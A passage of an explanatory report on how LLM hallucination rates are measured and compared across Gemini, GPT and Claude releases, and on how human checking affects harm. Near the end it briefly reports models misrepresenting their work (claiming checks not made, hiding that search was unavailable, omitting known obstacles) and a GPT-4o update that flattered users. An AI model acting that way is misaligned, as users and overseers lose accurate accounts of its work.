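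Both figures can be right. The 0.8% figure is a better guide for someone asking everyday questions, and the HalluHard results are better for a lawyer or researcher who needs citations. Improving one of these rates would not necessarily improve the other.

### Repeated tries

Testers often ask each question only once, which hides how much a model's answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants.

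The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five had the ability, because they reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

The same method would be useful for factual questions, although this test does not measure hallucination and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Suppose a model hallucinates on 3% of questions on a single try. If it gets the same three questions in 100 wrong every time, it will still have missed only those three after four tries. But if every question has an independent 3% chance of going wrong on each try, about 11 questions in 100 will go wrong at least once in four tries.

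Errors a model makes intermittently and errors it makes every time need different remedies. Comparing two answers to the same question, as Kalai and colleagues did, can catch many intermittent errors but not consistent ones.

### Changes to the questions

An old model and a new one are easiest to compare when both take the same test. But as models improve, testers replace questions that have become too easy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version than on the old one, so the company warns against comparing scores across versions.

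Removing easy questions affects some scores more than others. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 30, and the tester then removes 25 questions that it got right. Its accuracy falls from 50% to 33%, its error rate rises from 20% to 27%, and its net score falls from 30 to about 7. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate stays at 40%, because the denominator excludes questions the model got right. The real revision also added and corrected questions, which could have changed that rate.

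A tester can also distort a comparison by choosing questions that particular models got wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept an opening prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four tries. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, which a later model with the same ability would not repeat on the same prompts, so it would tend to score a little higher.

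### Test questions in the training data

If test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model can learn those answers without becoming more reliable on anything else. One check is to compare its scores on published and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models at the launch of the revised test. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average difference was 0.2 points.

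That result shows that the published questions are about as hard as the private ones. It is weaker evidence about future leakage, because the company had just released the new public set and developers had little time to train on it. If a later model did much better on the published questions than on the private ones, leakage would be a likely explanation.

### Grading errors

Automatic graders make mistakes, which matter most when hallucination is rare. Suppose a grader misjudges 2% of true claims and 2% of false ones. If 1% of a model's claims are false, the grader will report a rate of about 3%, because most of the claims it flags are true. If training then halves the real rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls by only about one-sixth, to about 2.5%.

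HalluHard's judge agreed with two human checkers on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was correct, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two checkers agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. They checked only ten responses, all to research questions, so the figures are rough. Errors of this size cannot account for a fall from 60% to 30%, but they could easily change the order of models with similar scores, such as Opus 4.5 at 60.0% and GPT-5.2 at 58.8%, both without search.

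AA-Omniscience uses a single grading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For another of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies to reduce bias towards models from the judge's own family. Such bias should matter less when the grader only compares a short answer with the correct one. Even so, a tester who changes the grader should regrade the old model's answers.

### Answer length

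Longer answers give a model more opportunities to make a mistake. If every claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a response with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a response with 50 claims has about a 40% chance. A new model that writes more may therefore look worse than its predecessor when errors are counted per response, even if its error rate per claim is the same.

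The per-claim rate has the opposite weakness, because adding safe background information lowers it. In the example with 600 claims, adding 600 true ones would lower the rate from 4% to 2%, but the reader would still receive all 24 false claims.

Fan and colleagues check at most five claims per response, which stops long responses from dominating the average but does not show how many unsupported claims a user reads. When they raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions, its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims they could check rose from 1,184 to 1,454 despite this limit, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 547 to about 651.

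### The GPT-6 Astra launch page

Published figures can also change without any change in the model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. Copies from the early afternoon listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. Eastern time, the page listed 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, both figures had returned to their original values.

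OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the test run. It said it had made the changes so that the figures would best estimate the performance users could get. That is a reasonable explanation for a score of 60%, but a few percentage points could double a rate of 4.2% or reduce it to zero.

The changes also affected the size of the apparent improvement. With the original figures, the rate fell by 8.0 percentage points from Sol to Astra, or 66%. With the temporary figures, it fell by 7.4 points, or 79%. The relative reduction was larger even though the absolute reduction was smaller, so a reader needs both. A fall from 60% to 30% and a fall from 1% to 0.5% both halve the error rate, but among 1,000 answers the first prevents 300 errors and the second prevents five.

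A model's settings can affect its score as much as random variation can. OpenAI raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

A percentage also means little unless the reader knows which questions were used to measure it. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged. If the launch-page figures come from such cases, they do not estimate how often Astra hallucinates in ordinary use, because users flag conversations where something seems to have gone wrong.

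### What zero errors can show

A model that doesn't hallucinate on any of 1,000 test questions may still have a hallucination rate above zero. If the rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 independent questions would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A much higher rate would probably have produced at least one error.

In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p for which

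(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of questions. For large n, p is close to 3/n. A clean result on 100 questions leaves an upper limit of about 3%, and one on 10,000 questions leaves about 0.03%. To show that a rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million questions without an error.

A false-answer rate of 0.3% would still be consistent with the test. At that rate, a service that answered ten million similar questions a day would give 30,000 false answers daily.

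Abstentions raise the upper limit on the hallucination rate among attempted answers. If the model abstained on 600 of the 1,000 questions and got the other 400 right, that limit is about 0.75%. It is higher still if the grader misses some hallucinations.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the questions the tester wants to draw conclusions about. If an airline samples them from its passengers' questions about baggage, the limit applies only to such questions, and only as long as passengers keep asking similar ones. No number of sampled questions can show that a model never hallucinates.

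### How to report an improvement

A good report of an improvement gives the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. It also compares both versions under the same conditions. With invented figures, it might read:

The developer asked both versions of the model the same 3,000 short factual questions in English, once each, without web search and with the same prompt and grader. The old version got 1,500 right and 900 wrong and abstained on 600. The new version got 1,560 right and 450 wrong and abstained on 990. Wrong answers fell from 30% to 15% of all questions, a reduction of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 17) or 50% (45% to 55%). Right answers rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance. People regraded 200 answers and disagreed with the automatic grader on four. The developer did not test long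 answers, conversations, other languages or repeated tries. It also did not test whether the old version would make as few errors if it withheld its least confident answers.

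## What the record of released models shows

Released models give far fewer wrong answers than they did in 2025, though the decline has been uneven. Google's models now abstain on many questions where they used to guess, while OpenAI's have improved mostly by answering more questions correctly. The clearest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, because an outside company put the same questions to every model.

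### Google's models on AA-Omniscience

In late 2025, Google's models guessed more than almost any others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, both had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that they gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions they did not get right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro was nevertheless the most accurate of the 40 models tested and had the highest net score, 13. Only four models scored above zero.

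The Decoder reports an accuracy of 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. The model's net score of 13 and hallucination rate of 88% imply an accuracy of about 54% and about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it could answer more questions correctly. The rate at which it guessed when it lacked the answer did not change.

The opposite happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026. Its accuracy was almost unchanged at about 55%, but its hallucination rate was about 50%. The table converts these figures into answers per 100 questions and adds Gemini 4 Argon, which was evaluated on the same version of the test later that year.

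| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51 | 7 | 42 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro and abstained on about 17 more, without losing accuracy. It therefore scores higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The newer model can't simply have declined more questions at random, because withholding 17 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random would have removed about ten right ones.

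Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have lost some right answers. It would have the same totals if it had become too cautious on some questions and learned the answers to others.

Argon reduced wrong answers further, but this time right answers fell too. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and four fewer right ones. Argon is still the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. But it left about four in ten questions without a full answer.

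### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right on the same version of the test. Its reported hallucination rate varies between 51% and 54%. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives 54% for Astra and 15% for Argon, which was the lowest rate among leading models at the time.

Judging by the rates, Argon looks more than three times as reliable as Astra. Argon gave about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions and Astra gave 19 or 20, which is still a large gap. But Astra also gave 12 more right answers, so which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows their scores per 100 questions.

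| Penalty | Threshold | Argon | Astra, if its rate is 51% | Astra, if its rate is 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 51 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47 | 54 | 53 |
| 1 | 50% | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| 3 | 75% | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | −15 | −107 | −117 |

The two models tie at a penalty of almost exactly 1, which is the penalty AA-Omniscience uses. Astra is better for a user who can easily spot a wrong answer or who loses little by acting on one, while Argon is much better for someone who needs 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, both models score lower than a model that always abstains, although neither was told about a penalty that high.

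The comparison also doesn't show which model is better at judging its own answers. Per 100 questions, Astra gave about 12 more right answers than Argon and about 12 more wrong ones. To match Argon's results, Astra would have to withhold about 24 answers, half of them wrong. Withholding answers at random would not achieve this, because only about a quarter of Astra's answers were wrong, but a moderately good confidence filter might. Comparing the models' full risk-coverage curves would settle the question.

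The two companies reached this tie in different ways, one mainly by getting more answers right and the other by abstaining more. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of questions right with a hallucination rate of 81%, The Decoder reported. That means it got about 49 of every 100 questions wrong and abstained or was partly right on the other 12. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 24 more right answers than GPT-5.1, about 30 fewer wrong ones, and only about six more abstentions. Argon gave three fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro, 33 fewer wrong ones, and 36 more abstentions.

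Both OpenAI's and Google's changes over the year count as reductions in hallucination, but OpenAI's were more useful to people who want facts, and Google's to people who mainly want to avoid false claims.

### Claude and the newest Gemini models on the revised test

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original test and is 4% on the revised one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50% on the original test, so Google achieved a 70% cut between the two models. Comparing that 50% with Argon's 4% on the revised test would overstate the cut as 92%.

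The next table gives results on the revised test at the start of November 2026, calculated from scores Artificial Analysis published. Where those scores don't determine an exact result, the table gives a limit.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | At most 66 | At most 18 | At most 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 |
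| Gemini 4 Argon | Under 49 | 2 or 3 | 4% | No more than 46 |

Opus 5.5 ranked third in accuracy with 66% at its second-highest effort setting. Its accuracy at the highest setting, where it earned the net score of 48, therefore can't have been above 66%. Argon is not among the top three net scores, so its net score can't be above 46. Because it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

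Carbon looks like a better compromise than Argon for most purposes. It gives at least ten more right answers per 100 questions and only two or three more wrong ones, so it scores higher at any penalty for wrong answers up to about 3. Argon could score higher only for users who would set a larger penalty.

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With one point for each right answer and three points deducted for each wrong one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

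These positions were nearly reversed a year earlier. Claude 4.1 Opus led the ranking before Gemini 3 Pro arrived, with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. That implies about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%, which was one of the lowest at the time, when Google's was 88%. Ranks are safer to compare across the two versions of the test than percentages, because every model in a ranking answered the same questions. Caution doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a company's models, since Google's went from one extreme to the other within a year.

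### The rise from o1 to o3

OpenAI's figures go back further, and the earliest show a setback. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, the technical report released with the two reasoning models in April 2025, compares them with the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate on PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
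| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3 and tripled from o1 to o4-mini. These rates appear to be shares of all questions, unlike the AA-Omniscience rate. If so, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 left 8%.

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. Consistent with this, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, o3 therefore scores higher than o1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.7. o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1 and more wrong ones, so it was worse whatever the penalty. OpenAI attributed this partly to o4-mini's size, since smaller models know less.

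Even if the explanation is that the model made more claims, the question remains why it made them. Right-or-wrong rewards could be one reason, because they raised accuracy but trained away abstention in the small models that Gao and colleagues tested. OpenAI said only that more research was needed to understand the cause.

On SimpleQA, the next-generation gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers, so the earlier rise in hallucination was not a permanent effect of training models to reason.

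### OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has since reported an improvement with nearly every major release, but each claim has its own test and baseline. The GPT-5 figure below comes from the model's system card, the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures from Aigazine, the GPT-5.5 Instant figure from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the GPT-5.6 figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The Astra figures come from Forlini, and the GPT-6 Sol result comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

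| Release | Baseline | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | o3 | Prompts resembling ChatGPT use, with web search | 78% fewer responses with a major error |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT use | Responses with a major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT use | Responses with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8% |
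| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Apparently GPT-5.3 Instant | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | 37.3% fewer inaccuracies |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets of difficult prompts | Error rates over 60% lower on one set and about 30% lower on two |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets of difficult prompts | Error rates about 60% lower on all three |
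| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently user-flagged conversations | Hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged conversations | About half as many mistakes |

The reductions for GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cannot reliably be multiplied into one overall fall, which would be about 91% between May and September 2026. The three figures come from different tests, and a later figure may not use the previous model as its baseline. OpenAI gave the name GPT-5.6 Sol to two models, one released in July for its coding and work products and one released in August for ChatGPT, so a comparison with "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either.

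The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5. Half of the improvement over GPT-5.1 reversed the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

The size of a gain on one set of prompts also does not carry over to others. OpenAI tested its models on three sets: prompts representing ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, prompts from conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A grading model with web access measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. GPT-5.6 Luna improved about twice as much on the medical, legal and financial prompts as on the other two sets. OpenAI's launch post reports that on the medical, legal and financial prompts, responses with an error were 62% less common with Luna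 than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. The 62% figure therefore overstates Luna's general improvement.

### Testing on errors that users flagged

Testing models on conversations that users flagged for errors may favour a newer model over an older one. Testers have a good reason to use these conversations, because errors are rare in ordinary use and a test needs plenty of them. But suppose two models each consistently get five questions in 100 wrong, though not the same five. If users flag the older model's five errors and the tester puts those questions to both models, the older one will get all of them wrong and the newer one will probably get most of them right. The newer model will look far better, although the two are equally reliable, because nobody had used it yet and so its own errors are missing from the test.

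How much this matters depends on which models made the flagged errors. OpenAI says the conversations in its GPT-6 tests came from users of its earlier models. If few of them were with GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra is reasonably fair.

The August results for GPT-5.6 are more convincing than those for GPT-6 because GPT-5.6 Sol cut errors by about 60% both on flagged conversations and on the set that represents fact-heavy conversations in general. Choosing conversations where the older models failed can't explain the second result.

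For GPT-6, OpenAI measured whether responses in flagged conversations contained any error and whether they repeated the error the user had flagged. Astra improved on both measures, most of all when it had little time to reason, which should help people who use the fastest settings. However, the scores on the launch page are each model's best at any level of effort, according to a disclaimer that Forlini quotes, so users of a faster setting should not expect 4.2%.

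Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate how much of a difference might be due to chance. If the test used a few hundred conversations, chance would be unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 12.2% to 4.2%, but it might explain a smaller gap between two later models.

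The independent results on AA-Omniscience are the best reason to believe that OpenAI's models improved substantially. Wrong answers fell from about 49 to about 20 per 100 between GPT-5.1 and Astra, on questions that neither OpenAI nor its users chose.

GPT-6 also improved on a related test. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message disclosed this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra at maximum reasoning effort, and nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol in a slightly updated version of the test. A model that fails this test may present facts as though it had looked them up. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol also misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not made. OpenAI chose those tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results are weak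 evidence about ordinary use.

In a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on a task. Leaving out a known obstacle is closer to lying than to hallucination, because the model has the information. This result therefore can't be converted into a hallucination rate or added to the figures for GPT-6.

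### Two updates that raised the error rate

A model can also start to hallucinate more after an update that keeps its name. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. With the same update, the model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

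That is about three more wrong answers per 100 questions. If OpenAI used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The change is still small, and many people would accept it in exchange for much better replies to someone in a crisis.

An update aimed at emotional support can also affect a model's factual accuracy. GPT-5 may have lost some factual knowledge, as a small model did when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary instruction examples. A shift towards answering instead of abstaining would also have raised its hallucination rate, and the two explanations would call for different remedies.

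The second case is more recent, and errors rose on more measures. GPT-6 Luna is the model that ChatGPT uses for people on the free version, on the low-cost Go plan or without an account. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated it to give more concise answers with less "excessively flattering language", as Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports in French. In OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

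OpenAI published the six results only as a chart, so the increase is hard to quantify. The new version still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Errors therefore fell overall across three months of releases, though the last release reversed part of the improvement.

The average answer in OpenAI's health tests became about 12% shorter, falling from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and shorter answers would normally contain fewer errors. If the six measures include errors per response, as OpenAI's August tests did, the model must have made more errors in less text.

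Brevity alone is unlikely to have caused the decline in accuracy, because a much larger cut in length has come with an improvement. When OpenAI first released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, their answers on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, were about 45% and 35% shorter than those of the GPT-5.6 models they replaced, according to OpenAI. Both also made substantially fewer factual errors on flagged conversations.

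It is also surprising that reducing flattery did not make the model more accurate. A model that tells people what they want to hear will sometimes confirm their false beliefs, so training against flattery should remove some errors. Either the training removed those errors but added a larger number of others, or the flattery that OpenAI removed was mostly a matter of tone, such as compliments at the start of a reply.

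Other scores fell as well. These are the results that Infobae reports, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The health scores are weaker evidence of hallucination than the six factuality measures. HealthBench checks whether a response covers the points that doctors think it should, so a short answer can lose marks for leaving something out even if every statement in it is true. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, but GPT-6 Sol and Luna had already lost marks on HealthBench in September when their answers became shorter, even though they were making fewer factual errors.

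OpenAI released both updates knowing these results, which suggests that it judged the benefits to be worth some factual accuracy.

### What developers disclose

When hallucination rates differ between released models, developers seldom explain what changed in training, so outsiders have little basis for a view of the cause.

OpenAI describes its training in general terms. It says that Astra trained on diverse, filtered data sets and learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. GPT-6 Sol and Luna used the same types of data and training, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the methods as similar to Astra's. These descriptions do not include how many training examples end in "I don't know", what reward an abstention earns, or whether a wrong answer earns less than an abstention. OpenAI researchers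 co-wrote the paper by Kalai and colleagues that recommends penalties for confident errors, but the description of Astra's training does not mention such a penalty.

GPT-5.6 is a partial exception. OpenAI says that the August version of Sol makes fewer mistakes because it makes better use of the sources it finds, but it did not publish how it trained the model to do this. The improvement may not help with questions that the model answers from memory.

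OpenAI has been more open about flattery. Infobae reports that in April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, explaining that it had given too much weight to immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI thus identified a specific fault in the training reward. No equally specific explanation has accompanied any of the changes in hallucination rates described above.

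Information about training data is also limited. In *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gave OpenAI's public summary of that model's training data a C+ on one scale and a D+ on another. The lab found no equivalent summary for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results on hallucination are easier to find than the methods behind them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reports that OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub to publish hallucination rates and other safety results on an ongoing basis. A system card, by contrast, covers a model at launch.

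Google publishes model cards, which are shorter. Its card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) describes the general architecture, lists types of data such as web documents, code, images and audio, and mentions instruction examples, reinforcement learning and human preferences. It does not explain how the company trains a model to abstain. The most striking change in the record, the drop in wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, therefore has no public explanation detailed enough for others to reproduce it.

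Anthropic's system cards likewise list types of data and name broad techniques, including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. The company also publishes the constitution it uses in training Claude, under which the model should be calibrated and acknowledge uncertainty. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and rewrote it in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Both documents describe the behaviour the developer wants, but not the rewards or examples meant to produce it. Claude Fable 5.1 gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which shows that a model can still guess often when its developer has stated calibration as an aim.

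Anthropic has also published research on the mechanism, including Lindsey and colleagues' study of familiar names, but that work doesn't explain why a later Claude model guesses more or less than an earlier one.

### Why no single lever gets the credit

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like a result of post-training, because accuracy barely changed while abstention rose sharply. Several methods could have produced these results. Google could have fine-tuned the model on unfamiliar questions labelled "I don't know", increased the reward for abstaining, or trained the model to estimate its confidence and had it abstain below a threshold. Each would turn wrong answers into abstentions and leave most correct answers in place.

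Developers also change several things at once. OpenAI reports that it improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. If the changes that affected factual accuracy were as widespread, even OpenAI might struggle to tell which one mattered most. Astra gave 24 more right answers than GPT-5.1 on AA-Omniscience, which could reflect a larger model, better data, more reasoning before each answer, or all of these.

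A product's error rate can fall for reasons other than training. The instructions a developer places before every conversation can make a model more or less cautious, and so can the amount of reasoning a setting allows. In ChatGPT, web search can supply a fact the model never learned. A lower error rate helps users whatever its cause, but it is evidence about training only if these conditions stayed the same.

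The October update to GPT-6 Luna comes closest to a controlled comparison. The two versions were three weeks apart and had the same name, and OpenAI described in advance how it wanted Luna's answers to change. But it did not say what it had changed in training. New example answers, a reward for brevity and a penalty for praise could each have made the answers shorter and less flattering, and each might have affected factual accuracy differently.

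A developer could separate these causes by training two versions of the same starting model with only one difference between them, then asking both the same questions. Researchers such as Gao and colleagues routinely do this with small models, but it would be expensive for a frontier model. Publishing the model's error rates after each stage of training would be cheaper. The developers of OLMo 3 released the model from each stage, so Becker and colleagues could tell that preference training was the stage that raised the share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote.

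## Whether a lower rate makes models safer to rely on

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, so the fall in wrong answers does not by itself show that people are harmed less. Harm also depends on how many questions people ask and how serious the consequences of each mistake are.

### From error rate to harm

The expected harm from a model's false answers can be written as:

harm = questions asked × error rate × share of errors not caught × cost per error

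In this invented example, a company's staff ask a model 10,000 questions a month, and it answers 10% of them wrongly. The staff catch 80% of the wrong answers, and each one they miss costs the company $50. The company then switches to a model that is wrong half as often.

| Situation | Questions | Error rate | Errors not caught | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | $10,000 |
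| New model, same habits | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | $5,000 |
| New model, more use | 25,000 | 5% | 20% | $12,500 |
| New model, less checking | 10,000 | 5% | 50% | $12,500 |

More use and less checking each raise the total harm above its original level, but less checking is worse. When the staff use the model more, they receive 23,750 right answers instead of 9,000, and the harm per question falls from $1 to 50 cents. When they check less, they receive only 9,500 right answers, and the harm per question rises to $1.25. The company's only gain from checking less is the staff time it saves.

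### Less checking

People who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or defective in a way that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. Of 24 participants who met a silent defect right after a visible failure, 12 fixed it, compared with only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, but the result suggests that a single success can make people less attentive.

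Rare errors are also harder to spot. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports labelling experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where 10% of items were targets, people missed 51.1% of them on average. Combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate in that condition, because a majority vote misses a target when most voters miss it. The participants were not checking a chatbot's answers, but many chatbot errors are rarer than one in ten.

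The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

In a survey reported in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), 85% of respondents said they dealt with hallucinations by consulting outside sources. But the programmers who missed silent defects were confident, so self-reports are weak evidence that checking works.

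Paying people to check a model's output becomes more expensive as the model improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes a reviewer who can either submit the output unread or spend effort looking for errors. For example, suppose the reviewer earns 8 units for each correct output, and catching a share e of the errors takes effort worth e²/2 units per task. If the model's error rate is p, the reviewer does best by choosing e = 8p.

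| Model's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Error rate of the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% |

Halving the model's error rate from 10% to 5% makes the finished work worse. To keep the reviewer catching 80% of errors, the employer must pay 16 units per correct output at a 5% error rate and 80 units at 1%. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the cost of sustaining the reviewer's effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

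Their remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If the employer in the example plants errors in 5% of tasks and replaces the old payment with 16 units for each planted error caught, the reviewer catches 80% of errors however good the model is. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, or the reviewer will learn to look only for the planted ones.

In Yin and colleagues' model, reviewers know the error rate. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) study workers who may misjudge it and who divide limited time between projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI raises total output, because they can spend less time on each project and complete more. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers total output.

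This evidence makes the objection serious, but the harm from less checking is limited. If nothing else changes, halving the error rate increases harm only when the share of errors that people miss more than doubles. People who already miss 51.1% of errors cannot miss twice that share. Complacency is therefore a greater danger in offices with careful reviewers than among casual users who hardly checked before.

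A product's design also affects how well people check its answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), users judged AI answers faster when they saw either passages from the source or an explanation written by a language model. But the explanations led them to rely on the AI too much and miss more of its errors, so source passages are the safer aid. For answers that combined several pieces of information, neither worked as well as the full document.

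### More use

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reach so many people that even a low error rate produces many false answers. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the AI company Oumi tested the overviews on 4,326 searches. They were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

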